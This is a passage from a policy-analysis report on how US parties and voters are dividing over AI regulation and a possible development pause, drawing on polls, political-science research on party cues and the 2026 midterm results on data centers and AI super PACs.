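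The party's possible presidential candidates are also paying more attention to technology. For Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 X posts from 38 accounts associated with 21 possible Democratic contenders, along with 3,868 press releases from 16 officeholders. Mills and Curi reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026) that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in the releases between the start of January and mid-October. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases.

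But technology is a much broader category than AI risk. Data centers and bans on phones in schools drew the most mentions, so a governor who banned phones from classrooms could add to the total without taking any position on AI. The analysis also covered only Democrats, so it is impossible to tell whether they have begun to talk about technology more than Republicans do or whether politicians in both parties are talking about it more. Reset Tech's US director, Rishi Bharwani, told Mills and Curi that Democrats were "taking a meaningful advantage" on AI, but his organization has an interest in persuading politicians that regulation wins votes.

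Even so, the contenders evidently expect the subject to help them. They have some reason to, since Democratic voters are now more worried about AI than Republican ones (Pew Research Center, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI*, 2026). To stand out in a crowded primary, a candidate could go further than the others and endorse a halt. Upswing's counts don't show how many of the 21 would do so.

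### Republicans who want restraint

Some Republicans departed from the president's position as warnings from AI companies grew louder in September. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said a warning from Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Outside Congress, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has been among the loudest Republican supporters of state regulation. Steve Bannon has called for federal action, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

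Few of these Republicans have asked for anything like a pause. Thune's plan would let development continue while companies tested their models, and the kind of state law DeSantis favors could hardly halt development nationwide. Rogers came closest, but he was running in a swing state, where distancing himself from an unpopular president may have helped him. Their statements are better evidence that Republicans can express concern about AI without much political risk than that they would vote to stop it.

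Vice President JD Vance, who could inherit much of Trump's following, is harder to place. In a remark that Jacobson and colleagues quote, he told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. That was close to Trump's position, but Vance said it more than a year before the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, so it may be a poor guide to how he would campaign in 2028.

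Across Congress as a whole, the parties are closer on AI than their leaders' speeches suggest. Newsweek used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

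Close averages can hide differences between the parties. Congress has done little about AI, so many members presumably have short records, and two parties whose members had mostly said nothing would get similar scores. A party split between fierce skeptics and boosters could also have the same average as a party of moderates. But if Republican legislators already treated AI safety as a Democratic cause, the scores on safety should have looked more like those on data centers.

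### Whom voters trust on AI

By the end of September, neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do a better job on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

Three earlier polls were about as close. NBC News polled registered voters in the spring (Newsmax, *Poll*, 2026). Fox News published its own survey in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. The New York Times and Siena University polled voters in September (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026).

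| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | 19% | 20% | 33% neither, 24% about the same |
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 51% | 46% | none |
| New York Times/Siena, 8–13 September | 40% | 42% | none |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 23% | 21% | 39% neither |

All four leads are small enough to be sampling error. Mills and Curi reported that likely voters in a September YouGov poll trusted Democrats more, but gave no figures. The answer options seem to have affected the results more than the month of the poll. When people could say they trusted neither party, a third or more did so, and when they had to choose between the two parties, they split almost evenly. A campaign that cites only the two-party figures will overestimate how many people have made up their minds.

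The Democrats trailed by only two points on AI in the Times/Siena poll, but they led on every other issue, with leads of 7 points on the economy and 10 on the deficit, so their general popularity did not carry over to AI. Discontent with Trump had not helped them much either. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI, nearly three times as many as trusted the Democrats to do better.

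Democrats did lead by 32 points among voters under 30 in the Times/Siena poll, though Republicans led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. In Fox News's April survey, independents preferred the Democrats on AI by 54 percent to 46. That lead is narrower than the one on corporate fraud, which Egan considered small. A year of Democratic primary debates about AI could easily change these numbers.

### Data centers and catastrophe

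Someone who tells a pollster which party handles AI better may be thinking of electricity bills. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) pointed out that the Times/Siena pollsters did not ask for voters' views on AI safety. A party could therefore become associated with the backlash against AI over utility bills, lost jobs and local data centers without becoming known for preventing a catastrophe.

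The Democrats are well on their way to becoming the party of the backlash against AI. Data centers are the only subject on which Newsweek's scores separate the parties, and a leading topic in the contenders' press releases. By late October, New York was the only state that had passed a moratorium on data centers, and House Democrats had drafted a resolution against government bailouts for AI companies if the "bubble" burst.

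Neither measure would stop a company from training a more dangerous model. A developer blocked in New York could build in Ohio, and a ban on bailouts matters only after investors have lost their money. A national moratorium on large data centers would slow frontier development, because training needs enormous computing power, but companies could still use the centers they already have. Some proposals that Mills and Curi describe address catastrophic risk more directly, such as requirements for kill switches that would let people shut a system down.

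Among politicians, concern about catastrophe is less clearly Democratic. Sanders and Casar talk about it, but so do Hawley and Rogers. Democratic voters are more likely than Republican voters to see a high risk of human extinction, though most voters in both parties do not. Republicans who oppose data centers may also be more open to that concern than their party's voting record suggests. In the Times/Siena poll, Democratic opponents cited the environment almost twice as often as Republican opponents, who were more likely to say they distrusted AI in general. An organizer could talk to those Republicans about keeping AI under control without first persuading them about the climate.

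Campaigners for a pause therefore have to decide how closely to tie it to the fight over data centers. The backlash can supply angry residents, local organizations and politicians who already criticize AI companies. But if the pause became part of a list of Democratic demands about electricity rates and corporate tax breaks, Republicans could oppose it along with the rest. Jacobson and colleagues' account of issue placement suggests that this could happen even if Republican legislators had no particular objection to a pause. Campaigners would be safer working with Democrats on data centers and keeping the pause in a separate bill with sponsors from both parties, although Democrats might not want to share the credit.

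### What a Republican claim would require

Republicans are unlikely to support a halt while Trump leads them and opposes one. His successor would need a reason to change the party's position and enough support to survive doing so. The obvious opportunity is the 2028 presidential primary, if a candidate wins votes by attacking AI companies and the others conclude that defending them is a mistake. Sitting Republicans could then change their positions, as Karol found politicians often do.

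A party that claimed AI risk would need a reason that suited its voters. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. A Republican version of a pause would probably stress national security. It might depend on an enforceable agreement with China, or restrict the most dangerous systems while encouraging everything else. It would also need something smaller than a new cabinet department to run it, since Republican state legislators were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democratic legislators of expanding government's capacity to deal with AI.

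Thune's work on testing rules could be a first step toward a pause, because a party that has voted to make companies test for catastrophic risks has accepted that the risks exist. But most Republicans might support testing and go no further. To win their support for a pause, a sponsor would need allies they already trust, such as military officers or an industry threatened by AI as directly as bail insurers were by pretrial software.

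A vote in the next Congress could make it harder for Republicans to take up AI risk. If Democrats brought the Sanders–Casar bill to the floor and nearly every Republican voted against it, Republican members would have a record to defend, and Republican candidates would have a Democratic proposal to run against. Some would still change their minds after a frightening accident, but they would have to explain why. By the time Republicans choose a nominee in the summer of 2028, Democratic candidates will have had more than a year to establish AI risk as a Democratic issue.

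## How voters divide once party leaders do

If Democratic candidates campaign for limits on AI over the next two years while Trump argues for speed, many voters will first hear of a pause from politicians they already like or dislike. The standard account in political science is that opinion then divides by party, starting with the people who follow politics most closely. Democrats and Republicans have already begun to differ about AI, although party leaders may not be the main reason.

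### From politicians' messages to poll answers

The political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how people form the opinions they give in polls. In his model, people must notice and understand a message to receive it, so those who pay attention to politics receive more. They tend to reject messages that conflict with their values or party loyalties, but only if they know enough to see the conflict, and often the easiest clue is who is speaking. The messages they accept stay in memory as reasons to lean one way or the other. When a pollster asks a question, they recall a few of those reasons and give the answer that most of them support.

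When leaders of both parties say the same thing, partisans have no reason to reject it. Attentive people on both sides then change their views together, and inattentive people follow more slowly because they hear less. In Zaller's best-known example, the Vietnam War, attentive liberals and conservatives both supported the war while leaders of both parties did. After the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against the war, but attentive conservatives mostly did not.

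A hypothetical example shows why attention to politics matters. Suppose voters could hear ten messages for a pause, all from Democrats, and ten against it, all from Republicans. A Republican who follows politics closely hears eight of each. She knows which party each message comes from, so she accepts seven of those against a pause and only one of those for it. She will almost certainly tell a pollster that she opposes a pause. A Republican who rarely watches the news hears two of each, doesn't notice who they came from, and accepts all four. Because he has accepted two on each side, his answer to the pollster could change from one month to the next.

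Attentive voters are also more likely to vote in primaries, which should worry a Republican senator considering support for a pause. Most Republican primary voters could turn against a pause while a national poll still showed Republicans evenly split on it.

### What happens when a party endorses a policy

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen tested how far party loyalty can outweigh what a policy does. He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative college students with strong views on welfare and gave each a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version was more generous than any real program, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month and adding full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 a month, offered only partial insurance, and stopped after 18 months. Cohen also varied which party backed the plan, with either 95 percent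 of House Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans in support, or the reverse.

The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when they did not. Once the students knew what their party thought, liberals were no more likely than conservatives to prefer the generous plan. Yet the students said the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government had influenced them most, and they ranked the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican last.

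Cohen's participants were committed partisans. The report quoted a politician from each party, so besides the endorsement, the students saw how someone on their side might justify the plan. In a later experiment, Cohen found that a party's support worked by changing what people assumed a policy would do and which moral values they connected with it. He expected this to happen most with ambiguous policies. A bill to ban superintelligence would be ambiguous to most voters, since few could say which systems it covers.

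*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two survey experiments, one on drilling for oil and gas and one on immigration, that tested whether it matters how far apart the parties are. Participants read competing arguments, some strong and some weak, and the experiments varied whether they learned which party was on each side and how polarized the parties were.

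Without party labels, a strong argument usually defeats a weak one. In earlier research on a proposed casino, which Druckman and colleagues cite, one strong economic argument moved opinion by 41 percent, even against several weak moral ones. In the Druckman team's own experiments, participants relied more on party endorsements and less on arguments when the parties were polarized, and were more confident in the opinions they formed this way. Campaigners who hope to persuade Republicans with expert warnings would therefore do better to reach them before the parties polarize over AI risk. Afterward, the same warnings would probably persuade fewer people, and those who disagreed would be surer of their opinions.

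Loyalty is hard to separate from ideology in most political research, because a conservative Republican usually agrees with conservative leaders anyway. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope separated the two by using issues, such as the minimum wage, on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. They could therefore truthfully attribute either position to him. Many Republicans moved toward whichever one they read. Those most likely to move were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives, and people who knew little about politics.

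That last group seems to contradict Zaller, who expected inattentive people to change less. But Barber and Pope put Trump's position directly in front of everyone, whereas outside a survey many inattentive people would never have heard it. If news about AI became hard to avoid, as it might after a serious accident, Trump's opinion would reach people who now ignore the subject, and they might follow him more readily than his better-informed supporters. (The same would be true if he changed his mind and supported a halt.)

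Gabriel Lenz found a similar pattern in real campaigns. For *Follow the Leader?* (2012), he used repeated surveys of the same voters to see whether they changed their candidate to match their opinions or their opinions to match their candidate. Mostly they changed their opinions. In the 2000 presidential election, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore disagreed about investing Social Security money in the stock market. Many voters who learned the candidates' positions adopted the one held by the candidate they already preferred. Lenz found that voters were more willing to judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy. A Democrat who won in 2028 for other reasons could therefore bring many Democratic voters around to a pause.

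Opinions can also lead people to change parties. *Policy basis of group sentiments* notes that researchers often treat people's views on issues as a result of their party identity, but cites evidence that views on culture war issues can cause party identity. Voters who feel as strongly about AI as many do about abortion might leave a party that ignored them. Polls show widespread worry about AI, but they give little evidence of how many people feel that strongly.

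### When voters don't follow

Real campaigns may influence people less than these experiments suggest. PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* (2025) reports that when Rasmus Skytte studied party cues in real news rather than invented articles, most people barely changed their policy views. Real reporting typically contains more information about the policy, so readers may rely less on a party's opinion. But a voter sees many reports over two years, and effects too small to notice from one report could add up.

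Other research also finds that information weakens party influence. John Bullock, in a 2011 study quoted by Druckman and colleagues, concluded that substantial policy information generally affected partisans at least as much as party cues, and sometimes much more. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested whether information or careful thought reduced the influence of party cues. Clear policy information did, but encouraging participants to think harder had no measurable effect, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*. By contrast, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, found that prompting people to form an accurate opinion affected how much they reasoned along party lines. If campaigners have to choose, they are probably better off explaining which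 systems a pause would stop and which would stay in use than asking voters to set party aside.

That information would not necessarily win Republicans over. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* reports that policy details matter more than party cues when people can readily classify a policy as liberal or conservative. Details had the most influence when they revealed a policy's ideological direction by showing the values at stake and who would gain or lose. The cabinet department in the Sanders–Casar bill is easy to classify, so a Republican might oppose it without guidance from Trump. A halt on training new systems is harder to classify, so the same voter might look to the party for guidance.

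People also follow their party less when they doubt its motives. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people were significantly less likely to follow their party's position after reading that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced it. Supporters of a pause could raise this doubt about Trump, since some of his backers in venture capital oppose limits on AI. Opponents of a pause could raise it about the AI executives who want a slower pace.

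An endorsement seems to carry more weight when it comes from an unexpected source. In Cohen's first experiment, students of both ideologies preferred plans that went against the supporting party's reputation. When Republicans supported the plans, the generous one averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. Democrats have a reputation for regulating business, so a Republican senator's support for a halt should persuade more people than another Democrat's. In an experiment on an energy law, Bolsen and colleagues also found that support from some politicians in each party changed how partisans reasoned about the law, while a bipartisan consensus did not. A bill might therefore benefit from a few Republican sponsors even if most of the party opposed it.

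News stories warning that AI is dividing the country may both narrow and widen that divide. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that people moderate their own positions because they dislike the picture of a divided public, but also come to dislike the other party more. A Republican who read such a story might become less hostile to regulating AI in general, yet even less willing to accept a Democrat's bill to do it.

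### How the parties changed places on AI

The Pew Research Center has the best record of party opinion on AI. It has regularly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes the independents who lean toward it.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Which party was more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
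| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

A 14-point Republican lead in concern became a 7-point Democratic lead in five years, as concern rose 25 points among Democrats and 4 points among Republicans. Since 2023, concern has risen 10 points among Democrats and fallen 10 points among Republicans.

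Even so, the gap between the two parties' voters was half as wide in June 2026 as it had been in 2021. People who describe AI as newly polarized are right that voters now lean the same way as their parties' best-known leaders, and if both trends continue, the gap will soon be wider than it was in 2021.

Concern changed most at the ends of the political spectrum. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among moderates in either party. This roughly fits Zaller's prediction, because people with strong ideologies tend to follow politics more closely. But ideology is only a rough measure of attention, so this breakdown is an imperfect test of a theory about attention.

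The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the Republican share barely moved, from 70 percent to 68. Republicans had become less concerned about AI in general, but not noticeably more optimistic about its effect on jobs. Anyone trying to revive their concern could start with jobs, though people who fear unemployment might want retraining or a tax on AI companies rather than a pause.

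Another survey, conducted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March 2026, found a party gap of the same size, with 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans viewing AI negatively. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with the center, called the relative lack of polarization "particularly striking" at a time when Americans were divided on almost everything else.

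### Going slower, and falling behind

The parties differ more about how fast AI should develop. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. Most Republicans therefore still disagreed with their president. Among all adults, 64 percent said development was too fast and 27 percent thought the pace was about right, the Los Angeles Times reported.

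In a recent poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, Politico sorted people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. According to Blaze News, those on the left preferred pausing AI development to reduce its risks over continuing it by 58 to 28 percent, and those on the right did so by 44 to 40 percent.

The two sides were closer about the danger itself. On each side, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although more people on the left saw a significant risk, 26 percent compared with 17 percent on the right. Some voters on the right therefore already have a fear that a politician could appeal to, and the harder task is to persuade them that stopping is the right response.

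Competition with China makes that task harder. In a June survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 34 percent of Democrats thought it important to be the leader in AI. That 20-point gap is nearly three times the gap on general concern. Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Politico's respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep a lead.

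Pollsters who describe the choice differently find more support for caution. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. The careful option did not say that the United States would lose its lead, so voters could choose it and still hope to keep that lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that Change Research, a polling firm, mentioned this sacrifice in April and still found a majority for stricter regulation, which is a much milder demand than a halt.

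### Whether leaders caused the shift

Trump's remarks in September 2026 cannot explain Pew's figures from June, or why Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer caution in the Fox News poll of December 2025. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports another poll from before the remarks, in which Democrats were also more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC poll began two days after Trump's United Nations speech, but without an earlier poll that asked the same question, it is impossible to estimate how much the speech affected that 22-point gap.

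But Trump had made his preference clear well before September. The Pew Research Center quotes him as declaring that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Republicans who cared about leading in AI agreed with him, whether or not he had persuaded them. Republicans' general concern about AI had started to fall by 2024, before he returned to office, although the first drop was only 4 points.

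Democratic leaders are less likely to have caused the change among Democrats. Democratic concern rose 5 points between 2024 and 2025 and another 5 by June 2026, while the party's leaders in Congress were slow to take up the issue. Some Democratic voters may have reacted against Trump and the technology executives around him, much as Cohen's students rejected plans that the other party supported. Others may have formed their views from news about layoffs and data centers, or from using AI at work. Concern among Democrats would rise under any of these explanations, so the trend alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

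Voters can also divide without prompting from party leaders, because they apply old beliefs about business and government to a new technology. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that local policymakers were already divided by party over AI regulation in 2022 and 2023. They disagreed more about what government should do about AI than about what AI would do. A survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI's economic effects align with existing political preferences. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reported that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. Politicians could build on those differences, but the survey does not show that politicians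 created them.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor four forms of AI moderation, including measures for safety and against bias. Because these attitudes matched what party leaders were saying, the study takes this as a sign that leaders influenced voters. But voters might have chosen those parties because they already held such views, or leaders might have followed their voters.

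Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that left-right ideology made no difference to how strongly people favored AI rules that put safety ahead of innovation. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, and asked them to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety first, and those who saw AI as risky favored safety more strongly. These comparisons combined all seven countries, so the average could have hidden a party divide that existed only in the United States. The proposals also had no politicians attached to them, whereas American voters will rarely see a pause bill without knowing which politicians support or oppose it.

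No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned Americans to learn where the parties stood on AI policy and measured whether their opinions changed. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by describing the same temporary halt to several groups of Republicans. One group would read about the halt with no names, another would learn that Sanders had proposed it, a third that Trump opposed it, and a fourth that Hawley had joined Sanders as a sponsor. If Sanders's name alone drove away many supporters, campaigners would have good reason to look for a different sponsor. If only Trump's opposition did so, campaigners would lose those Republicans whoever introduced the bill, and distancing themselves from Democrats would gain them little.

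## What AI politics delivered in the 2026 midterm elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 were an early test of the claim that a cause gains money and votes when a party adopts it. Democrats spent heavily on ads attacking data centers and won both chambers of Congress. But the ads were not about halting AI development, and voters had several other reasons to turn against the president's party.

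### The result and the exit polls

Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats by 2 December, with a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana still to come (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). They gained 45 House seats and will hold 56 seats in the Senate (The Korea Times, 2026, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*). That leaves them four Senate votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

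Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, for a total of 56 percent. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that this combined share was 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans.

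Other polls suggest that few people voted mainly on AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that AI ranked last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, less than 1 percent of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. These results are compatible with NBC's, because a voter can call several issues "major" but name only one as the most important.

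The 26-point gap between the parties in NBC's poll is also much wider than the 7-point gap in concern about AI that Pew found in June. Democrats may have come to care more about AI during the campaign. But people who had already decided to vote against Republicans may also have told the pollster that every complaint about the party mattered.

### The advertising

*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on general-election ads about data centers by late October, based on figures from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Democrats accounted for $140 million, Republicans for $28 million and independents for $5 million. More than half of the total went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. The total is large for a new issue, but it is only about 1.5 percent of the $11.6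 billion that AdImpact projected for all political ads in this election cycle, according to Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms*.

The Democrats' lead in spending came late. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports, from the same firm's data, that ads supporting Republican candidates cost slightly more ($22 million) than ads supporting Democrats ($21 million) from January to August. The two parties' ads differed more in quantity than in message. Both parties' ads complained that data centers received too many tax breaks and drove up electricity bills. Almost all of the ads in the general election were negative too, so many Republican candidates were running against data centers while Trump promoted them.

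Few political ads defended data centers. AdImpact found none that made an overtly positive case for them, although Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* describes at least $2.5 million of television ads in Ohio that praised the jobs data centers bring. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) reports that 42 percent of the political ads that mentioned data centers on those platforms in January were supportive and 31 percent were critical. By October, it reports, only 3 percent were clearly supportive and 57 percent were critical.

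Democrats may have gained a better reputation on the issue in return. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to Climate Power, a climate advocacy group (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). The group has an interest in that result, but even half that lead would contrast with September, when voters trusted the parties about equally on AI as a whole.

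### Two committees funded by the industry

People in the AI industry mostly fought over regulation through two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

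Leading the Future had raised about $125.8 million by 29 October, Truthdig reports. Of that, $100 million came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Amodei gave the group $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. Public First's backers, many of whom work in the AI industry, want stricter rules for it, which would fall far short of a halt.

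The table's totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and its figures for the most expensive primary come from Stan.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races then undecided | 10 |
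| Democratic primary in New York's 12th District | more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | about $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law.

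Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also advocated regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Brockman later dropped plans to give the super PAC another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

The biggest surprise in November was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator, Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans backed by Public First also did badly, while the Democrats it backed did better, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. A candidate's party seems to have mattered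 more than which side of the AI industry paid for the ads.

The spending also did not reliably win candidates over to the funders' positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. The winning candidates backed by Public First could be just as independent once they have to vote.

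The largest donors to Leading the Future mostly favored Republicans in their overall political giving. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, totals that probably include their gifts to Leading the Future. Democrats who supported a pause could expect donors like these to spend more against them. This year's results suggest that Democrats can survive such spending more easily when the national mood favors them.

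### How much AI had to do with it

The day after the election, Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were "AI boosters" on its scorecard, and concluded that lawmakers with such records were the most likely to lose. To support that conclusion, Newsweek would have to compare them with Republicans who survived similar races, but it did not give the survivors' scores. On the same scorecard, the average Republican in Congress leans toward the boosters on data centers, so boosters may just be common in the party. If, hypothetically, 85 percent of Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, about 13 of every 15 losers would be boosters even if voters had ignored AI.

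The list was also incomplete, because some Republicans' defeats, including those of Scott DesJarlais of Tennessee and Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, became known only after Newsweek published it. In the Senate, Newsweek counted two boosters among five defeated Republicans and called that 60 percent, when it is 40. Newsweek may have included Graham, but she had no score because she had joined the Senate only in July, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*. A better test would be whether Republican boosters lost more ground than Republican skeptics in districts that Trump had won by similar margins.

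A survey of 1,000 adults in August offers somewhat stronger evidence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that people who opposed data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 percent, and that opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But voters often adopt the views of a candidate they already support, as Lenz found in earlier campaigns, and a single survey cannot show which came first.

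Republicans who changed their position gained little from it in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, who had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", said this year that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, also reversed his position. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, and Paxton lost his Senate race to James Talarico. Voters may have doubted that such late changes were sincere, especially since the state kept issuing some permits after Abbott's announcement, or they may have voted for other reasons.

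Voters were angry about high prices and the war with Iran and worried about corruption, The Korea Times reports. People who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, as did those whose finances had worsened over two years, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Many of the Republicans quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's grip on his party is in question* discussed Trump's role, and none blamed AI for the party's losses. John Sununu, who lost a Senate race in New Hampshire, blamed the Trump family's business dealings.

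Data centers are hard to separate from those complaints, however. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that data centers combined the two because their builders got tax breaks while residents' electricity bills rose. The National Republican Senatorial Committee had warned that the issue was hurting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who lost to Sherrod Brown. Democrats had spent nearly $28 million on the issue there and Republicans nothing, yet 55 percent of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, about the same as nationally. The ads may have changed what Ohioans thought of Husted, but they don't seem to have made AI matter more to them than to other Americans.

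CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republican voters opposed having a data center in their area but still voted for their party. Most plausibly, the issue helped Democrats in some close races in a year when they would have won the House anyway.

### Whether a vote against a data center is a vote for a pause

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Sanders's figure of 46 out of 47 may include votes on other dates.

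Many of these measures fell short of a complete ban. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A measure in Maine lasts 180 days. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*.

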